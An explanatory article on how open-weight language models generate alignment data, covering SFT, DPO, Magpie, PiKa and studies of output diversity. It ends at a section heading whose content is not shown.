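# Alignment data generated by open-weight language models

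## What alignment data is and who can write it

Alignment data consists of the examples and comparisons that teach a language model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its makers intend. In the early 2020s, paid workers produced nearly all of it. Language models have since come to produce much of it. At first these were mainly closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Many researchers would rather use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whether that works depends partly on the quality of the data these models generate and partly on whether they were themselves trained on a closed model's output.

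### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained language model only assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Given the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", it may well continue with more requests, since the web has pages of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this made-up request to illustrate what OpenAI's customers were typing. The paper introduced InstructGPT and a three-stage training recipe that developers still follow in outline.

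The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to the career question, say five concrete steps with a sentence on each. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each training example contains a prompt and a response, with no worse answer for comparison.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers to the career question, one offering five distinct steps and the other rephrasing "stay positive" five times. A labeller marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements like this are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

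The labeller can be a person or a model. A judge is a language model that receives the answers along with written instructions on what counts as good, and returns a score or a verdict. To build a reward model, which is more specialised, developers usually take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on many labelled pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The labeller therefore has a 73% chance of picking A if its reward is one point higher than B's, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher.

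Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last and needs only prompts and something that can score answers. The model writes its own reply to the career question, the scorer rates it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. InstructGPT's scorer was a reward model. For mathematics or code, a program can check the result instead, an approach called verifiable rewards. A program can check that the career reply contains five ideas but can't measure how good they are, so career advice still needs a reward model or a judge.

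*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a more recent version of this pipeline, from the Allen Institute for AI. The Instruct data cover 2.15 million prompts for SFT and about 260,000 for preference training, which is followed by RL. Later stages did not always improve the 32-billion-parameter model's scores. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by a model, rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after preference training, then fell to 59.8 after RL. Its safety score was highest after SFT, at 92.1, and ended at 89.5.

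### What DPO does with a pair

Olmo 3's preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced and the one behind most of the preference experiments on open-weight data. It trains on pairs directly, with no separate reward model. For a single pair the loss is

$$L = -\ln\sigma\big[\beta\,s(y_w)-\beta\,s(y_l)\big], \qquad s(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

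and training minimises the average of $L$ over all pairs in the dataset. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $s(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response has become since training began. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near that reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

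The formula follows from the RL objective. The model that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. This leaves the bracket in the loss, which uses the model's own probabilities in place of a reward.

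A gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The pair's weight in this step is largest when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and it falls slowly as the gap widens. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the gap is zero and the weight is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, about 0.14, and the weight has only dropped to 0.47.

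DPO rewards the relative margin between the chosen and rejected responses without constraining their absolute probabilities, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026). *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but also raised the probability of other responses close in meaning to the chosen one. In longer training, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) taught small models to prefer "No" over "Never" and often saw the probability of "Yes" rise sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

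They attribute this to the two responses sharing parameters, so that the more similar the model's internal representations of them are, the more training against one also lowers the probability of the other. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar responses largely fixed the refusal problem, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. A pair therefore needs both a correct label and responses that differ in the right way. Changing the algorithm may help less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after statistical correction.

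### Four parts, and three degrees of openness

A language model can supply the prompts, the responses, the labels, and the test items used to check the trained model. Each can come from a different source. For example, a customer may have typed a career question, an open-weight model may have written two answers, and GPT-4 may have ranked them. Calling such a dataset "open" or "synthetic" doesn't show who or what produced each part.

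Models also differ in how open they are. With a closed model, outsiders see only the outputs that its owner's service returns. An open-weight model is released with its parameters, but often with no information about its training data. For Qwen 3 32B, a widely used model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even the pretrained base is unavailable. Fully open models, such as Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus, also come with their training data and code. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, included both families because their data and checkpoints from each stage of post-training are public.

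### From contractors to GPT-4

OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts with written answers, the reward-model set 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs, and the RL set 31,000 prompts without labels. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the training aligned the model with a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Small groups of annotators remained common. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety dataset from Peking University that 28 annotators labelled.

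*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, March 2023) showed how cheaply a model could write alignment data. The group started from 175 human-written examples and used a version of Self-Instruct to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions with answers, which cost under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. In blind comparisons, the fine-tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The judges were five of the student authors, so the score is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

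Alpaca covered only the SFT stage. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used models to generate preference data. Four models answered each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They were drawn at random from a pool of 17: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and fourteen open-weight models of very mixed ability. GPT-4 then compared the four answers side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. That gave 255,864 scored responses. A reward model trained on these scores alone agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time across four datasets, a higher average than earlier open reward models achieved. Agreement was 71.0% when the training data also included human comparisons.

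In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid using a closed model at any point in training. Their system, ALMoST, replaced the judge with the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes the better answer. Five set-ups of the original LLaMA, from 30 billion parameters down to 7 billion, answered each query, and ALMoST ranked the answers according to which set-up wrote them. For the career question, the 30B answer would count as chosen and the 7B answer as rejected without anyone reading either.

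The rule is often wrong in individual cases, so Kim and colleagues discarded suspicious pairs, partly with a reward model trained on 20,000 ranked answer pairs from StackExchange. About 13,000 comparisons remained. A second reward model, trained on these comparisons, picked the best of four sampled answers to build about 20,000 demonstrations, and later scored answers during reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the finished 7B model to Alpaca in 55% of comparisons. People had still written the 14 example conversations behind most of the prompts and ranked the StackExchange answers.

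### Does imitation copy ability, or only style?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported a sceptical result the same spring in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on broad ChatGPT dialogues lowered scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia entities, from 17 to 10 for the 7B model and from 20 to 15 for the 13B model. The imitators' style became much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81% of the time, up from 13%, and nearly all its answers sounded authoritative, including wrong ones.

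Two of the paper's results make this less of a concern for alignment data. Imitation worked when it was narrow. Training on 6,000 generated question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13B model's score to 27, against ChatGPT's 31. The imitation models also picked up ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew. Imitation is therefore suitable when the aim is to transfer behavior rather than knowledge, and Gudibande and colleagues recommended it to anyone who already has a strong base model.

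Later work has superseded the finding on reasoning. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing that SFT on a reasoning model's outputs can greatly improve smaller models' reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined one such model, a 7B Qwen model trained on outputs of the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, and found that it exceeded the reasoning limits of its base model, which RL alone did not do.

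Since 2023, student models had become stronger, and their training text had shifted from short replies to long worked solutions. The datasets had also become far larger. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at roughly 10 billion. Gudibande and colleagues had said that only better base models or an unwieldy amount of imitation data could close the gap, and developers had since obtained both.

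Researchers still disagree about what students learn from a teacher's data. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats the data's reasoning style and domain knowledge as separate, each with its own effect. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured whether models spend more effort on the problems that take people longer. Distilled students matched the human pattern less well than their own base models did, and their reasoning had little structural similarity to the teacher's. These findings concern how the students work and don't contradict their gains in accuracy. The 2023 result on facts seems to have held up better. In Olmo 3's 32B Instruct model, preference training and RL together raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 74.4 to 93.4, but raised the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, only from 23.7 to 25.0.

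### Why people want a substitute

Cost is usually the first reason given for generating alignment data with open-weight models, but it mostly supports using models instead of people. Lambert estimates that one preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model, and his example of the model is GPT-4o, which is closed.

The case for open weights rests instead on licensing, access to models' reasoning, reproducibility and privacy. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. Closed services also stopped returning their models' full reasoning, which Lambert gives as a reason developers turned to open teachers. Open weights make work easier to reproduce because a downloaded model stays the same, whereas the owner of a closed model can alter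 or retire it. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that a black box in the pipeline makes some scientific questions hard to answer. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building. Generated text can still contain personal details, though, because models memorise names and phone numbers from training data and can reproduce them, as Ziems and colleagues describe.

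### Three tests

A dataset from open-weight models can replace one from closed models or people in three senses, and success in one doesn't imply success in the others.

Substitute data should train a student model to perform its tasks as well as the data it replaces would. A clean test keeps the student, prompts and training method fixed and changes only the source of the data. Published comparisons often change more than that. ALMoST and Alpaca both start from the 7B LLaMA, but ALMoST also went through RL, so its 55% win rate against Alpaca reflects both the data and the training method.

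**Behaviour** covers whether the student refuses, admits uncertainty and treats people as its makers intended. An average score can hide a failure in one area. On a multiple-choice test of alignment, ALMoST beat the 7B version of Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT conversations, on helpfulness (81.4 to 79.7) but lost on harmlessness (60.3 to 72.4).

**Independence** depends on how much of the data comes, directly or indirectly, from closed models or human labels. Data can be open without being independent, as Olmo 3 shows. Anyone can inspect its data, which includes answers from GPT-4.1, examples of tool use from GPT-5 and preference pairs that a GPT judge ranked. Other pairs set an answer from Qwen 3 32B against one from a much smaller Qwen model. Both Qwen models are open-weight, but Alibaba has not published their training data, so outsiders cannot trace the origins of those pairs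 any further.

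## Writing prompts and keeping the data diverse

Alignment data starts with prompts, since the responses and labels depend on them. Developers can collect prompts from real users or have a model write them, with or without human examples to start from. Model-written prompts are very cheap, but the main worry is repetition. A hundred thousand generated requests may be only a few thousand distinct ones in slightly different words.

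### Real users and human seeds

WildChat, the best-known public source of real prompts, records conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 652,000 conversations. Real prompts show what people want from a chatbot, but they need cleaning. To build a set of open-ended questions, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started with 37,426 short, non-toxic English queries from WildChat. GPT-4o sorted these and reworded the ambiguous ones, which left 26,070 questions with many possible good answers. Of those, 58% asked for creative writing of some kind and 15% for brainstorming.

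The answers in WildChat come from closed models. A developer who doesn't want to depend on those models can keep the prompts and have an open-weight model write new answers, but the prompts are still written by people.

Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, needs much less of that work. It starts with a small pool of human-written instructions. Each round prompts the model with a few instructions from the pool and adds the similar ones it writes. The weakness is that the new instructions tend to resemble the old ones. When Xu and colleagues ran the procedure with the open-weight Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the 100,000 instructions it generated followed patterns already in the seeds.

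### Magpie: a chat template with nothing in it

Xu and colleagues' Magpie method uses no seeds. It exploits the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every message to an aligned model. If a user types "What material should I use to build a nest?", the software puts one marker before the question to open the user's turn and another after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The model then answers by continuing the text.

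In Magpie's first step, the model receives only the marker that opens the user's turn. A user's message usually follows this marker, so the model writes one, and generation stops when it produces the token that ends the turn. In the second step, the software wraps this message in the full template and sends it back to the model, which answers it as if a person had written it. Repeating the two steps produces a dataset of prompts and responses. The developer can extend a conversation by adding the user marker again after the answer, and can get prompts about mathematics or in Chinese by putting a system prompt (a standing instruction) before the first user marker.

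Magpie requires control over the raw text that enters the model, which users have with open-weight models but normally not with closed chat services. It is less clear why the method works so well. Developers often exclude the user's words from the training loss so that the model learns only to produce the answers, yet Magpie still gets good prompts from such models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models memorise the distribution of instructions anyway, but they did not test this.

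The Magpie method was used to build two datasets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced Magpie-Air, with 3 million examples, in 206 GPU-hours, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced Magpie-Pro, with 1 million, in 614 GPU-hours. On a rented server, that works out to $0.12 per thousand examples for Magpie-Air and $1.10 for Magpie-Pro. Writing the prompts took about 3% of the time, and answering them took the rest. The models wrote prompts at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.25 (temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token). Higher temperatures made the prompts harder and more varied but slightly less clear. When answering, the models always chose the most probable token.

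The raw output needs filtering, and Magpie offers eight measurements for it:

- the length of the prompt and the length of the response;
- the task category, the prompt's quality and its difficulty, all rated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- the distance to the most similar other prompt, which exposes repeats;
- the score that a reward model gives the response, and the gap between that score and the one for an answer from the untuned base model.

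The main filter for Magpie-Pro drops prompts rated below average, exact repeats and responses with very low reward, then keeps the 300,000 longest remaining responses. None of the six filters tried on Magpie-Pro was best on every benchmark.

To test the data, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on each dataset. The table gives each student's win rate on two benchmarks, both judged by a GPT model. AlpacaEval 2 compares the student's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult user queries and compares the student's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

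| Training data | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from human seeds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| WildChat | people | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Magpie-Air, first part | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
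| Magpie-Air, filtered, new answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 300,000 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Meta's own post-training | unpublished | unpublished | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |

The comparison with Self-Instruct is the fairest one here, because the same model wrote both datasets and they are the same size. The student trained on Magpie's data scored almost three times as high. But the datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference in scores.

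The comparison with WildChat is harder to interpret. The student trained on Magpie data beat the one trained on WildChat with less than half as much data, but its advantage on AlpacaEval depended heavily on which model answered the prompts. When Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model of similar or slightly lower ability, answered the same prompts, the student's AlpacaEval score fell by a third, to within the margin of error of WildChat's. On Arena-Hard, the Magpie prompts kept a clear lead. Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of answering model matters little, which seems inconsistent with the AlpacaEval result.

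The students roughly match Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval. This is less surprising given that the Magpie-Air student is trained to imitate that model and starts from the same base. Still, the result shows that a few hundred thousand sampled examples are enough to reproduce most of the chat behaviour that Meta built with over 10 million.

Other abilities carried over less well. The student trained on filtered Magpie-Pro data solved 47.9% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, against 71.7% for Meta's model. Adding 150,000 Magpie-written prompts on maths, code and reasoning raised this to 63.1%. The student refused 80% of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in one test, and Meta's model refused 93%. An automatic safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the Magpie data, mostly for risky specialist advice, so the student had seen very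 few harmful requests that it could learn to refuse.

Magpie thus does well on the performance test for chat and less well on behaviour. It is independent in the sense that it used no human-written seeds and no closed model, but its prompts reflect whatever data Meta used to train Llama 3, which Meta has not released.

### Fewer, harder prompts

Most Magpie prompts are easy. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o rated the difficulty of Magpie-Pro at 2.65 out of 10 on average. One Magpie-Pro prompt is a request for a poem about the beauty of the ocean. Yin and colleagues built a dataset of only 30,000 examples with an average difficulty of 7.39. A typical prompt in their dataset is a question about how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, with follow-up questions on inflation, food imports and the risk of a bank run.

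They generated these prompts from personas, which are short descriptions of people, taken from PersonaHub, a very large collection derived from web text. Most of the personas were specialists in fields such as medicine, biology or engineering. GPT-4o received one persona at a time and wrote a demanding request to match it. The team used each persona only once and filtered out unsafe or uninformative requests. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each request, and an open reward model picked the best.

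Llama-3-8B trained on PiKa scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.1 when trained on the 300,000 filtered examples of Magpie-Pro and 28.4 for Meta's own model. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 33.5, 23.9 and 24.5 respectively. GPT-4o was the judge, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. It also wrote PiKa's training data and may favour its own style. With GPT-5 as judge, all three AlpacaEval scores dropped, but PiKa's was still the highest. PiKa brought no comparable gain on six tests with fixed answers, where it averaged 63.5, about the same as Magpie-Pro and below the 67.4 of Meta's model.

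To isolate the effect of difficulty, Yin and colleagues had a model rewrite 10,000 PiKa prompts into easier versions on the same topics, then generated new answers. The AlpacaEval score fell from 31.0 to 24.4 at a difficulty of 3.64, and to 21.9 at 2.91. They also generated prompts without personas, which had a difficulty of 3.11 and gave a score of 13.8, about 8 points lower than the easiest rewritten set despite being slightly harder. This is probably because nearly all the prompts generated without personas were close copies of one another.

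The most important result for open-weight data is in an appendix to PiKa, where Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.0 to 14.6. The difficulty rating stayed at 7.39 while the rated quality of the examples fell from 9.57 to 7.01, which suggests that the prompts were as hard as before but the answers were worse. Hard prompts seem to help only when the teacher can answer them well. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since Llama-3-70B-Instruct came out in 2024, but the paper did not test one. PiKa's evidence for hard prompts depends on a closed model throughout.

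### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity counts word sequences. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.67. "Time is a river" and "hours flow like water" score 1, the maximum, although they express the same idea, because distinct-2 only detects repeated wording.

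Embedding similarity tries to get at meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. It equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Averaging it over all pairs gives one number for a whole set of responses. For large sets of prompts, developers more often look at each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour,

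$$d_i = \min_{j\neq i}\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$. The average is 0.598 for Magpie-Pro, 0.497 for PiKa and 0.023 for PiKa without personas. Embeddings pick up topic, format and style along with ideas, which makes a given value hard to interpret.

The effective number of distinct answers avoids this by counting ideas directly. Someone, or a language model, first sorts the responses by the idea they express. If a share $p_i$ of the responses expresses idea $i$, the effective number is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

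$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Suppose 100 responses split evenly between two ideas. Then $-\sum p_i \ln p_i = -2 \times 0.5\ln 0.5 = \ln 2$, and the effective number of ideas is 2. If the responses split 90 to 10, the effective number is 1.38, because the second idea contributes little.

Different distributions can give the same effective number. If 87 responses share one idea and the other 13 each have a different one, the effective number is 2.05, nearly the same as for the even split. For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective number together with the share of the most common idea. A model with the uneven distribution can already produce 14 ideas, so a developer only has to get it to use the rare ones more often.

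### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* cast doubt on whether using several models solves the problem of one model repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues took 100 of their open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 open-weight and closed models, 25 of which they analysed in detail. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and compared the answers by embedding similarity.

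Individual models were very repetitive. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to one question exceeded 0.8, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 with each other, and used some of the same phrases to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

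Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each question and examined the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average. They could not determine why, but possible explanations are shared training data and training on other models' output. In the second case, nominally separate teachers would be less independent than they appear, because they would have learned from some of the same models.

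In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence, partly using the original responses from 43 open-weight models. Their main objection to the baseline is that two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated questions, whoever wrote them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.72 when the researchers identified them by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when they had a language model label the ideas. A score of 0.7 is therefore almost no evidence that two answers share an idea.

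The stricter baseline removes much of the effect. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs exceed 0.8, the level that the original paper treats as strong convergence. In the original study, 61% of all same-question pairs exceeded that level, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models' answers therefore still pass the threshold two to three times as often as the baseline pairs.

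The result for time metaphors also looks different on closer inspection. "River" appears in 90% of the original responses from the 43 models, but weaving appears in only 3%, and the rest is a long tail of rare metaphors. In a new set of 750 responses from 15 closed models, 617 offered a single metaphor. Those 617 had an effective number of 1.86 metaphors, and 85% of them used the river. Responses to this prompt therefore do concentrate on one idea, but time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

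The figure of eight models falls between two extremes. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them, as in a random draw, and if the models had nothing in common, all 50 would come from one. Eight is closer to the second case, so different models do bring some variety, though less than their number suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it, and describes the unrelated-question pairs only as a reference for the scale.

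Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also converge on that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up on comparing them with the models' because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers they collected.

### What people want and what models offer

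For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers leaned towards opposite values, a third was balanced and the fourth was the default output of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The values came from two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures, one running from secular to traditional and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning economic and physical security. For instance, a chatbot could respond to "I'm struggling with a loss" with comfort from faith or advice on how people heal.

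Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 open-weight and commercial models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, all 21 gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41% of the human preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional answers.

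This compares what people choose with what models write, so it doesn't fill the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues point to. The main analysis also leaves out cases where people chose the default Llama answer, which may make human taste look further from the models' output than it is. But what people would choose is what matters for preference data, and annotators can't choose an answer they aren't offered. When a model produced four answers by ordinary sampling, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time.

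Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The two figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested how this affects training, using prompts from the preference dataset PRISM and three sets of candidate answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the first set by ordinary sampling, 21 different models wrote the second, and Llama alone wrote the third when asked for four answers at a time. GPT-4o marked whichever candidate better fitted a given value, and the researchers used these choices to train two Llama models with SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. With either of the first two sets, the trained models beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. With the third set, they won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

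Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the data and to grade the outcome, so that only the candidates would differ between conditions. The experiment shows that diverse candidates let a model learn a preference, but it does not establish how well GPT-4o's labels match those of people who hold the values in question. The group later used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

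### Does more diverse data train better models?

Variety among candidate answers can be decisive in preference training, but the evidence for variety among prompts is more mixed. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 100,000 mathematics problems from a large pool in several ways and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. Random selection gave an average score of 37.2 on four competition-level tests. Spreading the selection evenly over clusters of similar problems raised the average only to 38.4, while choosing problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all four attempts raised it to 44.7.

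PiKa supports the same conclusion, since it beat Magpie-Pro with prompts that were harder but somewhat less varied by nearest-neighbour distance. However, its version without personas shows that the student does badly when prompts become near-copies of each other.

Whether it is better to select hard examples or random ones seems to depend on the size of the dataset. Gao and colleagues also built mixed datasets covering maths, code and other areas. They sorted the candidates into clusters and, within each cluster, either took the hardest examples (using length as a proxy for difficulty) or picked at random. At 100,000 examples, selecting the hard ones produced the better model. As the dataset grew towards 500,000, this advantage faded and random selection improved more steadily, probably because the hard examples were increasingly alike. Magpie's scaling results also suggest diminishing returns,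 since going from 300,000 to 3 million unfiltered Magpie-Air examples raised the AlpacaEval score only from 22.0 to 23.0.

These tests all measure problem-solving or general chat quality, so they don't show whether varied prompts make a student model's refusals or honesty more reliable in unfamiliar situations, where coverage might matter most.

### Ways to get more variety

Raising the temperature is the easiest thing to try, but it doesn't reliably increase diversity, since more random word choices don't necessarily produce different ideas. It made Magpie's prompts more varied, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in a model's answers.

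Changing the prompt has more effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor request on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. All five spread the answers more widely in embedding space. The poet persona raised a measure of how many independent directions the pooled answers vary in, from 13.8 to 44.8. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which is within the range of chance. The share of unclassifiable answers also roughly doubled, which makes the counts less certain. On this evidence, prompting varies the wording considerably and makes the most common idea less dominant,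 but its effect on the number of ideas is unproven.

Personas work better for writing prompts, perhaps because a marine biologist and a tax lawyer have different things to ask about, while two poets may still write about the same river. In PiKa, personas raised the nearest-neighbour distance between prompts about twentyfold. They also made the prompts much harder, so the gain in the student's score can't be attributed entirely to diversity.

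Using several generators adds less variety than one might expect because their answers are so similar. It still helps somewhat with prompts. Xu and colleagues used Magpie to collect over 11 million examples from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, and each family's prompts reflect a different company's post-training data. (A mixture of agents also combines several models, but it merges their answers into one to improve quality, not variety.) Developers lack even this source of variety when a model writes its own new prompts in repeated rounds of training.

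Asking for several answers in a single request looks like the most promising of the low-effort methods. The model can then avoid repeating its earlier answers, whereas separate samples tend towards the same one. In a variant called verbalized sampling, the model also gives a probability for each answer. Schaeffer and colleagues list it among the prompt-level methods that earlier work found to increase measured diversity. They did not check whether their own rewordings affected answer quality. A developer who adopts any of these methods needs to check this, because an unusual answer can simply be a bad one.

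## Writing responses with several open-weight models together

Once a developer has prompts, it needs one or more models to answer them. The evidence for choosing whichever available model scores best on benchmarks is weaker than one might expect, and some developers now have several models contribute to each answer.

### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

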